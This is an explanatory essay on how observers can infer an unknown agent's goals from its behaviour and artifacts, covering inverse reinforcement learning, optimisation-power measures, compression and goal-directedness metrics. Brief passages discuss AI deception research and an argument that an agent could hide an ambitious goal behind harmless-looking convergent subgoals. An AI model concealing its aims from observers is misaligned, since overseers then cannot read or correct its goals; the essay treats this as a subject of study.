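# Inferring the goals of an unknown agent from what it produces

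## What does it mean to infer the goals of an unknown agent?

Goal inference is the attempt to work out an agent's aims from what it makes, writes or does. Economists do this when they estimate shoppers' preferences from their purchases. Psychologists study how people do it with one another in everyday life. In machine learning, one version of the task is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses observed behaviour to estimate the reward that the behaviour serves.

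Most of this work concerns agents that the observer already knows a good deal about. An economist studying a shop's customers, for example, can assume they have human needs. Suppose instead that an explorer on another planet finds a working machine. Gears turn, a current runs through it, and now and then a metal disc drops out of one end. She wants to know what the machine is trying to do, if anything, or what its maker was trying to do with it. (How she could tell that anyone designed it is a separate question.) People who study AI systems are in a similar position. Developers train a modern AI system on data instead of programming its aims line by line, so they too have to infer its aims from its outputs.

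Saying that a machine "wants" something need not imply that it has an inner life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, illustrate the idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description can be useful even if we don't know what goes on in the bear's head.

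Many such descriptions will usually fit. A natural way to choose is to take the simplest, meaning the goal that allows the shortest description of everything the observer has seen. But it isn't obvious that this is the agent's real goal.

### What the observer has to go on

Sometimes the explorer has only a finished artifact, such as an idle machine or a heap of discs with no machine in sight. Prehistoric archaeologists face this all the time. In *Universal Translator Might be Needed to Understand ET*, an article from Space.com, the archaeologist Paul Wason compares their work to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, since they meet no living makers, have no readable texts and draw their inferences mainly from material traces. But archaeologists know more about the makers than the explorer does. An archaeologist who digs up a blade knows that its maker had hands and needed to eat.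 The explorer doesn't know even this much, and nothing on an artifact marks which effects were intended and which were by-products. If the machine gives off heat while it stamps out discs, its purpose may be to make discs, or it may be to produce heat, with the discs as waste.

A written plan would fill some of that gap, because it sets out steps in advance and may state their purpose, though it may also leave the purpose out. A work order to heat the chamber to 900 degrees contains an instrumental goal, which its author wanted as a means to something else, but omits the terminal goal, which the author wanted for its own sake. A plan may also never be carried out, and an author who expects readers can write to mislead them. The same worry arises with AI systems that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai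 and Nanda (2025) ask how to tell whether an AI system is deceiving people on purpose, which requires claims about its beliefs and goals. They accept the written reasoning as a sound guide for the models of their day, but doubt that it will remain a complete one.

Watching an agent over time lets the explorer see its choices, and choices in varied circumstances rule out many aims, but they cover only the circumstances that came up. Bellot and colleagues work out how much this matters in a favourable case, where the agent is competent and the observer already knows what it is maximising. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each turns out among its usual patients. It then meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the body fit all the earlier data equally well. On one model, treatment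 A now succeeds in one case out of five and treatment B in four out of five. On the other, A succeeds in four out of five and B in two out of five. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has absorbed, so she cannot tell which treatment it will choose, even though she knows its goal. Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when past behaviour lets an observer exclude at least one decision in a new setting, and in this example it excludes neither treatment.

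The observer can also experiment by changing something and watching the response. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, or it may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet. Watching it whine again won't show the owner which is true, but acting plainly sceptical might, because a dog that carries on regardless is probably following a habit. With a language model, the experimenter can change the information in the prompt and see whether the model acts differently. But an experiment tests only the explanations that somebody thought to compare, and it can change the thing being studied. Smith and colleagues found that some prompts that seem to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, in which case its false statement is honest.

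### Wants, beliefs and skill

Each of these outputs depends on three things the observer cannot see: what the agent wants, what it believes, and how well it plans. A change in one can cancel a change in another, leaving the output the same. For example, someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win but choosing moves badly, or trying to lose and choosing them well.

Beliefs can offset wants in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a small town on a grid, where a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café when a shorter one passes a doughnut shop. She may want the café and know that she would give in to temptation on the shorter route. She may have wanted noodles, set off for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. Or she may just be careless about routes. Her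 path is the same in each case, but an observer who wanted to buy her lunch would act differently depending on which explanation was true.

Researchers still treat this general problem as open. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes reward as fundamentally underdetermined by behaviour unless one assumes a correct account of how the agent's reward leads to its behaviour.

### A rover and some definitions

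A toy example makes the terms easier to define. A rover on an 11-by-11 grid can move one cell at a time north, south, east or west. Someone releases it at a corner, and it reaches the centre cell, five rows and five columns away, in ten moves, the fewest possible. The observer has no manual for the rover and has never met its builder.

The simplest description of what an agent wants is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, such as water, coffee, tea. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If water gets 0, coffee 1 and tea 10, the function also captures how much better tea is, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. An agent with those utilities would give up a guaranteed coffee for an even chance of tea or water. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent is assumed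 to seek the largest total over time. A cleaning robot might gain 1 for every crumb it picks up and lose 0.1 for every step it takes.

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. If the rover's move depends only on the cell it is in, its policy is a list of 121 entries, and the trip from the corner has revealed ten of them. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's skill and bias. If the cleaning robot has a single crumb on its left and a heap three steps to its right, a planner that looks one step ahead sends it left, while a planner with the same reward function that looks further sends it right.

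Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. They call a pair (p, R) that yields the observed policy a decomposition of that policy. The planner includes every way the agent falls short of pursuing its reward perfectly. Inferring a goal from behaviour then means working back from π to R without knowing p.

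Simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a given code. Hutter's *Algorithmic complexity* compares two strings of 32 digits. One can be described as "16 repetitions of 01", while the other, which begins 11001000, presumably has no description shorter than the string itself. In 1978, Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle, which uses this measure for statistical inference. Under this principle, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) puts it, the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them.

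Kolmogorov complexity uses a programming language as its code. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which one short line of code can print. The only part of that line that grows with the row is the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. But fewer than one in a thousand strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so people often use an ordinary file compressor instead.

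The measure also depends on the language, but only up to a constant. Take the shortest Java program that prints a given string. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of it makes it a LISP program, so the shortest LISP program is longer by at most the length of the compiler, whatever the string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the usual conclusion that this constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings. That doesn't help someone comparing two goals for the rover, each of which takes a line to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could even design a language in which the code for their favourite explanation is "0" and the code for every rival is enormously long. What makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

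Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise a hypothesis about goals as evidence comes in. The observer gives each hypothesis a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely her observation would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a walker is equally likely to be heading for a café or a bakery, and comes to a fork. If nine in ten people going to the café would turn left there, and three in ten people going to the bakery would, then a left turn raises the probability that the walker is going to the café from 50 to 75 per cent.

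The nine-in-ten figure came from an assumption about the planner (how people with a given aim behave), not from watching this walker. Evans and colleagues include such assumptions in each hypothesis, which specifies the agent's utility function, its starting beliefs, how steeply it discounts delayed rewards, whether it foresees its own lapses, and how much random error it makes. Their program then infers all of these together from the agent's choices. In one of their cases, the agent chooses the doughnut shop in two episodes out of three, but the program still assigns a 59 per cent probability to its preferring the vegetarian café, because temptation accounts for the lapses. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a similar calculation to infer an agent's goal along with its changing beliefs. All such methods need a prior probability for each way of planning. Armstrong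 and Mindermann note that the probability of a policy given a reward is a sum over possible planners, weighted by those priors, and is undefined without them.

### Predicting an agent and knowing what it wants

Success at goal inference can mean predicting what the agent will do next, or knowing what it wants well enough to act on that knowledge, for instance to help. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model that predicts this person will smoke tomorrow will nearly always be right, but a friend who mistook that prediction for a preference would offer cigarettes rather than help with quitting.

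Experimenters can score how well a program infers an agent's goals separately from how well it predicts the agent's behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) does this with simulated agents that move around grid worlds. A program estimates the agents' rewards from their behavior. The first score is the share of the true reward that an ideal planner collects when it pursues the estimated reward. The second is how accurately the estimated reward and estimated planner together predict the agents' moves in new grids, which have the same rewards but walls in different places.

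Misjudging an agent's skill can lead to much worse decisions for anyone who acts on the inferred goals. Regret is the value lost by following a policy that is worse than the best one. In the simulations of *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020), a method that wrongly assumed everyone was equally expert had about a hundred times the regret of a method that estimated skill and preferences together. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case a small bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

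More observation does not necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who has perfect knowledge of the environment and the agent's policy. She can predict every action, so she would learn nothing from watching more of them. They prove that she still cannot tell from this knowledge which reward function the agent has, even with a preference for simple explanations.

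## Can we tell that something was optimised before knowing what for?

To optimise is to push the world towards outcomes that rank higher by some standard. If the explorer knew what her machine was for, she could check how well it worked. She doesn't know, but most people in her place would soon feel sure that somebody had made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, asked in 2008 what could justify that confidence. If there is no standard to judge the machine by, a rainstorm or a clump of dirt would seem just as good a design.

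### Why metal and gears are clues

Yudkowsky starts with the parts. Metal is hard and keeps its shape for a long time. Anyone whose goal stays the same can keep using a tool that keeps its shape, so durable materials suit a great many purposes. Gears carry mechanical force from one place to another, which helps anyone who finds it more efficient to generate force centrally and distribute it. Most random shapes turning against each other would fail to mesh or would fly apart. When the explorer sees dozens of gears running smoothly together, she can recognise a good solution for transmitting force without knowing what the force is for.

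The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* puts this reasoning in terms of probability. Its example is a structure of giant metal pipes on a distant planet, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage currents. Builders who wanted cars, computers or paperclips would all need to move energy around, and the best way to do that probably depends little on what they were making. Instrumental convergence is this tendency of very different goals to call for similar means. The probability that a builder would lay such cables is therefore an average over everything the builder might want:

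P(cables | builder) = Σ P(goal) × P(cables | goal)

Suppose nine in ten of the goals a builder might have would lead it to lay cables, and that geology produces anything similar on one planet in a million. The explorer can then conclude, without guessing the builder's goal, that her find is about 900,000 times more probable if there was a builder than if there wasn't.

An observer can tell that something was optimised before knowing what for only if she can assume that goals follow some pattern. Suppose she sees only where a rover's trips end on a grid of 121 cells, and the first trip ends at the centre. The probability of that was 1 in 121 if the rover stops at random, and also 1 in 121 if it was heading for a particular cell but she has no idea which. So the first trip doesn't help her distinguish between the two. Then someone releases the rover from another corner, and it ends at the centre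 again. A competent rover with a fixed target was certain to do this, while a random one had a 1 in 121 chance, so the second trip favours the fixed target by 121 to 1. But if the rover picked a new target at random before each trip, she couldn't distinguish it from an aimless one even after a thousand trips.

Yudkowsky likewise argues that if an agent's goals were as disordered as television static, nobody could detect that it was achieving them. The observer only has to expect enough regularity to conclude, after finding cheesecakes at every alien site, that the aliens like cheesecake. He doesn't claim that minds never change their goals or that they all want the same thing.

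### Measuring optimisation in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a measure that needs a preference ordering and a set of possible outcomes. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the probability that a random pick would have done as well. Optimisation power is the logarithm, to base 2, of one over that probability:

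optimisation power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Each extra bit of optimisation power halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. The rover can end on any of 121 cells. If it prefers the centre to every other cell and ends there, its optimisation power is log₂ 121, or 6.9 bits. If its second choice is any of the four cells next to the centre and it ends on one of those, five cells are at least as good as the one it reached, so its optimisation power is log₂ (121/5), or 4.6 bits. If it prefers cells that are fewer moves from the centre, ending in a corner gives zero bits, because every cell is at least as good as a corner.

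Counting cells assumes that an unsteered rover is equally likely to end up in any of them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. The choice of default can change the score greatly. Suppose an unguided rover would make ten random moves from the corner. Only 252 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of moves end at the centre, so reaching it scores 12 bits. But if the grid lies in a shallow bowl, where nine in ten loose objects roll to the middle, reaching the centre scores only 0.15 bits.

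Because the measure uses only a preference ordering, the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with utilities. It uses the share of the default expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. But adding a catastrophic outcome to the list can then push the score towards zero, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. The article ends without a version that its authors find satisfactory.

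Yudkowsky himself raises a more basic difficulty, which is that an observer can always invent an ordering that puts the actual outcome at the top. If a coin is flipped thirty times, a mind might have wanted exactly the random-looking string that results. That mind would have hit a target of one in about a billion, which is 30 bits of optimisation, but the same is true of every string the coin could have produced. The score is therefore meaningless unless the observer has some other way of finding the ordering. Yudkowsky's own remedy, a form of minimum message length, is to credit a mind with a goal only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. The difficulty is less serious for the gears, because the explorer can rank them by how well they transmit force, using mechanics she knew before she landed.

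Even with a sound ordering, the score doesn't directly measure the evidence for an optimiser. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the score gives the probability of doing at least this well by chance, whereas Bayesian updating compares the probability of the actual outcome under chance with its probability under optimisation. If every optimiser were known to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces one that good only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, a rover that stops one cell short of the centre scores 4.6 bits, but if any rover aiming for the centre would have reached it, this one wasn't aiming for it. The reader allowed that the score might serve as evidence if an optimiser were equally likely to exert any number of bits, but that is a strong assumption when the skill of the machine's builder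 is unknown.

### Nature as a rival explanation

The explorer reasons much like William Paley, who argued for the existence of God on the grounds that living things, like watches, are too well put together to lack a designer. Yudkowsky agrees with creationists that shaking a box of atoms would almost certainly never produce a rabbit. He says their mistake is to overlook natural selection, which keeps useful random mutations and produced rabbits after a few billion years.

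Well-made parts are evidence of optimisation but not necessarily of intelligence. Natural selection has produced gears, electricity generators and conductors in living things. Animals also build on a large scale without working out the design. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, notes that coral animals build on a larger scale than the pyramid builders did, and that no beaver could learn to build a dam without the machinery its genes put in its brain. Minsky distinguishes intelligence by its speed. Evolution took a trillion bird-years to arrive at flight, while people took only hundreds of person-years. But a finished machine doesn't show how long its design took, so the explorer may have good reason to think that something optimised it and still not know whether that was a mind, a hive or natural selection.

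She also needs to know what the planet produces on its own. Grains of beach sand are durable and often nearly round, and a visitor who had never seen waves might take them for manufactured parts. A salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron would suggest a maker, because salt naturally forms cubes. A heap of mud would not, even though it takes far more information to describe grain by grain, so complexity doesn't settle the matter.

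Wolfram argues in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, including the weather, carries out computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. If he is right, we can't tell a machine from a storm by how sophisticated its computations are. But he also says there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to the weather's computations. Minsky had already considered whether storms and streams might be intelligent in their own way, and answered that they don't seem to solve the kinds of problems that need intelligence. Minsky's answer comes closer to explaining why the gears stand out, since they solve a recognisable problem.

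The explorer's knowledge of nature enters the measure of optimisation power through the default distribution. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that working out the right default is basically the entire problem. On an unfamiliar planet, the explorer would have to study a lot of geology before she could trust a figure like one in a million.

Another objection is that she has been guessing at a purpose all along. To call gears well made because they hold together assumes that they are supposed to hold together, but people build bombs to fly apart. *Instrumental convergence* accepts that there are exceptions. Someone whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors won't lay superconducting cables. The claim covers only the large majority of goals, and a few exceptions won't change the explorer's average much. Even a bomb needs a casing that lasts until it goes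 off. But the exceptions do limit what she can conclude from finding nothing useful, because somebody may have wanted a heap of fragments.

### Bottle caps, livers and Go players

Something a designer has optimised need not optimise anything itself. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan criticises definitions that say a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or doing something random. A lid screwed onto a water bottle meets this condition, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. But the lid is just a rigid object, designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

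Filan admits that this example doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's account, which also requires that no better description makes talk of goals unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, we can say that without saying it wants to, and we can likewise describe the lid as "a rigid object of this shape". Filan is uneasy with this answer, since some real optimisers might also be easy to predict from their source code. His second example is his own liver, which is complex and hard to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so it makes his bank balance much higher. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

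One reader replied that both objects are at least products of optimisation, since people designed the lid and evolution shaped the liver. Filan thought this important, but worried that the reader's wording would also imply that natural selection is the product of something that maximises the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader suggested looking at how a system copes with interference. A superintelligent lid would find ways to stay on however people tried to remove it, while an ordinary lid stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances. The explorer could put a wall in the rover's path and see whether the rover goes round it.

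Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings. For example, he can see that gradient ascent, a procedure for finding high values of a function, is an optimisation algorithm because each step improves the result a little. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition for systems in general.

Filan also found that the definition he was criticising can exclude real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go and choosing each move to win. Unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, even though he is clearly not trying to lose.

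The lid is good evidence to the explorer that somebody wanted to keep a liquid in a container, even though the lid has no goal of its own. She can't tell from the lid what they wanted the liquid for.

### What the means reveal about the end

*Instrumental convergence* points out that someone at an airport with a plane ticket probably bought it to go somewhere, and that it would be a mistake to conclude they enjoy buying tickets. The article makes the same point about a chess program that usually protects its pawns. An observer who thought the program wanted to keep pawns safe as a separate goal would be surprised when it sacrificed one to reach checkmate.

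One way to separate means from ends is to measure agents' ability by the means alone, then examine how equally able agents still differ. Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure scores an agent by how much observable reward it can obtain across a range of environments, so it undervalues a capable agent that wants something else, such as a paperclip maker rewarded only for staples. A more recent proposal would measure intelligence by how reliably an agent achieves the instrumental goals that most goals share, such as obtaining energy. The observer would then compare equally intelligent agents of the same design. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would gather energy in much the same way, and the difference in what they made would look like a difference in goals.

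The next step is to ask which changes to an agent leave its intelligence the same. Adding a habit of digging ditches and filling them in again makes the agent less intelligent, because it wastes effort, rather than giving it a new goal. For example, suppose an agent assigns a value to each of three rooms. It starts in one, which has exits to the other two, and it can never leave whichever room it enters next. The values of the two final rooms can be anything, but the value of the starting room must equal the higher of the two, because the agent will go to whichever room it values more. An observer could therefore treat the two free values as the agent's goals, even though they aren't labelled as goals inside the agent.

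This separation is imperfect because the goal can affect the score. An extremely impatient agent won't build up energy, and one that wants to die as soon as possible will score badly however cleverly it pursues that goal. An observer with a different physics could also misread what is left over. The method requires comparable agents, or one that the observer can modify, but the explorer has only one machine.

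She can often infer instrumental goals from that machine, but seldom the terminal one. In the calculation about the cables, if makers of cars and makers of computers are equally likely to lay cables, finding cables doesn't change the odds that the builder wanted cars rather than computers. A more widely useful part is better evidence that there was a builder, but weaker evidence of what the builder ultimately wanted.

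*Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals* illustrates this point with a farmer who turns the soil, sows seed, pulls weeds and fences out animals. Each step makes it more certain that the farmer is trying to grow crops, but the steps need not show whether the farmer plans to eat or sell them. According to the essay, an agent could hide an ambitious goal in the same way, by mostly doing things that would also serve harmless goals.

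Such behaviour can still rule out some goals. If a hated regime will seize any harvest, growing crops is evidence that the farmer isn't determined to deny it food. Specific choices can reveal more. A traveller who changes a few hundred dollars into local currency is probably planning small purchases nearby, while someone who stores gold at home may be worried that paper money will collapse. These clues are weakest when resources are easy to exchange, because the agent can acquire whichever is convenient and trade it later for what it needs.

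The explorer should therefore pay most attention to the parts of her machine that would be useless for most other purposes. The cables could be used in almost any project, but few projects need a metal disc of exactly this size. But the discs, like coins, may be a means to something else.

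## How could compression reveal a goal?

Yudkowsky's remedy for goals invented after the fact was minimum message length. Under this rule, an observer prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest total message, where the message states the hypothesis and then whatever it leaves open about the data. Suppose the explorer wants to report thirty coin flips to a colleague in as few bits as possible. Sending the flips directly takes 30 bits. If she writes that a mind wanted a certain string and got it, she still needs 30 bits to spell out the string, plus more to mention the mind. This message is longer, so she rejects the goal hypothesis even though it fits the data perfectly.

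In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky credits something with a goal only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the total message, and only if no description without goals is better. In his account of the first condition, the observer uses some of her evidence to establish that there is an agent, some to work out what it wants, and some to estimate how good it is at getting it. These findings must then explain more of the remaining evidence than she used to reach them. He calls the surplus an "epistemic profit".

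The test is useful only if goals can be stated in few bits, and there is some reason to think they can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2000 that a reward function is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. The rover's policy takes about 240 bits to state, at 2 bits for each of its 121 entries, while naming one target cell takes 7 bits.

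### Counting the rover's bits

Suppose the rover makes four runs, one from each corner, and reaches the centre in ten moves every time. The colleague already knows the grid, the starting corners and the number of moves. Each move is in one of four directions, so it takes 2 bits to record, and the raw record takes 4 × 10 × 2 = 80 bits.

Now the explorer tries a goal. Naming the centre takes log₂ 121 = 6.92 bits. Her colleague still needs to know the route. Every shortest path from a corner consists of five moves in one direction and five in another, and there are 252 possible orders, so picking one takes log₂ 252 = 7.98 bits. The total is:

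6.92 + (4 × 7.98) = 38.8 bits

That saves 41.2 bits, but she also has to send the statement "it takes a shortest path to a target". This may take a few bits or several hundred, depending on the language she shares with her colleague. She sends it only once, though, and each further run saves another 12 bits. If the statement took 100 bits, including it would make her total message longer after four runs but shorter from the ninth onwards.

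The colleague learns from the words "a shortest path" how competent the rover is. If the rover sometimes wandered, the explorer would need a looser statement that allowed more routes, so each run would need a longer description.

Yudkowsky's second condition matters if all four runs start at the bottom left corner. The explorer could then write "it makes five moves right and five up, in any order", which leaves the same 252 orders open. Stating the two numbers, each between 0 and 10, takes the same 6.92 bits as naming a cell. A description without a goal therefore compresses the record just as well, so the record gives her no reason to mention one.

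Runs from all four corners distinguish the two descriptions. From the top right corner, moving right or up would drive the rover into a wall, so the mechanical rule now has to specify left or right and up or down for each run. This adds 8 bits over the four runs, while the goal description does not change. A better mechanical rule, "it moves five cells away from each wall it starts against", would cover every corner. The explorer could test it by releasing the rover against the left wall, two cells above the corner. A rover heading for the centre would move five right and three up, whereas one following the rule would move only five right and stop three rows below the centre.

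According to Yudkowsky, a description of a system that includes a goal should be shorter than one that doesn't when disturbing the system ruins our predictions of its intermediate steps but not our prediction of where it ends up. Moving the rover to a new corner changes all its moves, but it still ends at the centre.

### Dennett's real patterns

Compression also offers an answer to a philosophical question about the intentional stance: are the beliefs and desires we attribute to one another really there? *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with a simpler case, a picture of 900 black and white dots. It has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black and ten white, forming five black bars. Dennett then adds random errors. Sending every dot separately takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions" is shorter as long as there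 aren't too many exceptions. If each dot has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. At 25 per cent it takes about 730 bits, and at 50 per cent it takes 900 and the bars have disappeared. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw record, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off. Someone could in principle arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew only Conway's rule could predict every cell perfectly, without ever thinking about chess, by working through a few hundred thousand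 generations of the whole grid. If she realised that the pattern was playing chess, she could guess the next move in her head. Dennett accepts that physical predictions beat predictions from goals wherever the two conflict, but they usually require far more computation than anyone can carry out.

This saves work, but it doesn't obviously save bits. Conway's rule fits on one line, and a colleague who has the rule and the starting grid can reproduce everything that follows without a further message. If only bits count, describing the chess player by its goal saves nothing more. A goal helps when the observer doesn't know the whole starting state or can't do the calculation. The explorer is in that position with the rover, since she uses 8 bits a run to describe details that its wiring might determine.

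A prediction such as "white will take the bishop" is not a compressed copy of the grid, because nobody could recover trillions of cells from it. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) criticises Dennett's view that simple high-level models are compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour. It argues that the way data scientists work undermines this justification for calling patterns real.

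Dennett also doubts that there is always one correct pattern. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each prediction. Both make money, and Dennett counts both patterns as real. He thinks the same can happen when two people interpret a third person's beliefs and desires. Their interpretations might predict her equally well over the years but disagree about some of her most important decisions, and no further fact would show which was right. Minimum message length would favour the shorter interpretation, but on Dennett's view that wouldn't make it the true one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment that considers only a system's outward behaviour, likewise accepts that the same system can generally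 be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare explanations based on goals with explanations based on mechanical rules. This is closely related to counting bits, because an event of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to report in the best possible code. If one explanation makes the report one bit shorter than another does, it makes the data twice as probable.

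A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps what a system has seen and done onto its next action. An agent is a goal together with a planner that usually chooses a best action for that goal but sometimes errs. The observer averages the probability of the behaviour over all the devices she is considering, does the same for all the agents, and starts with even odds between the two groups. Then:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) ÷ [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)]

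Averaging over the possible goals removes the need to count the bits for stating the goal separately. With four possible goals, each gets a quarter of the weight, which is equivalent to using 2 bits to name one.

Orseau and colleagues tried this with a triangle moving around a walled grid that contained four coloured balloons. They steered the triangle themselves and calculated how well two kinds of explanation accounted for its path. In one, the triangle was a device that could react only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead, which makes 24 situations and over 10¹⁴ possible rules. In the other, it was an agent that wanted one of the four balloons. The table shows their results converted into bits, where fewer is better.

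| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Set off towards one balloon, then went to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The odds favour an agent by about 940 to 1 for the straight path and by nearly 100,000 to 1 for the wandering path. The wandering path was almost twice as long as necessary, but its balloon was hard to reach by accident, so an agent can be quite clumsy and still be recognisable. For the path that changed direction, the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agent explanation would have taken 132.9 bits, which is longer than the device explanation.

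The random path exposes a weakness in the method. A raw record of its 100 moves takes 200 bits, which is fewer than either explanation takes. The calculation still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because it considers only two explanations. An observer should therefore also check that the more probable explanation takes fewer bits than the raw record.

Some systems can be described about as briefly by a rule as by a goal. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's example of a thermostat, for which "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature near the setting". The same is true of the rover on an open grid, where "always move closer to the centre" allows the same 252 paths from a corner as "it wants to reach the centre by a shortest path". A U-shaped wall with its open side towards the rover would distinguish the two descriptions,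 because a rover that only ever moved closer would get stuck inside it, while one that planned its route would first back away.

Compression can reveal a goal even in an agent that doesn't plan. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, includes a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

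The result also depends on what the observer penalises. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version that considers every possible program and gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ. But some of those device programs contain a planner. Anything an agent does therefore has a device description that is longer by at most the length of the planner, so evidence can never favour the agent by more than that fixed amount. They suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. But agents' planning is not penalised, so almost everything may then start to look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose counting the length of the goal twice, which seems rather arbitrary. When the observer has little data, such choices could decide whether it infers an agent or a device.

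### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures the strength of the evidence for a goal instead of classifying a system as an agent or a device. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer who knew nothing about the mouse's goal would need 1 bit to report each move. An observer who knew that it wants cheese and succeeds 80 per cent of the time would need 0.72 bits on average. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits (or 0.19 in the natural logarithms that the paper uses). A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1 bit.

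For longer tasks, the observer takes a utility function and considers every level of success that an agent could achieve on it. For each level, she constructs the most random policy that achieves it, so that she assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its success. In grid worlds, these policies follow the pattern known as noisy rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. A single number, β, sets how reliable the agent is. At zero it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The score of a policy π for a utility function U uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

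MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(action | state) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the agent does. Suppose the rover is equally likely to take each of its 252 shortest paths, and the utility function gives 1 for being at the centre after ten moves. One run then scores 12 bits, the same saving as in the message to the colleague.

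Doubling a utility function doesn't change the score, and no agent can score above zero for something it can't influence. A mouse that always fled from the cheese would score as highly as one that always found it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, but they note that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

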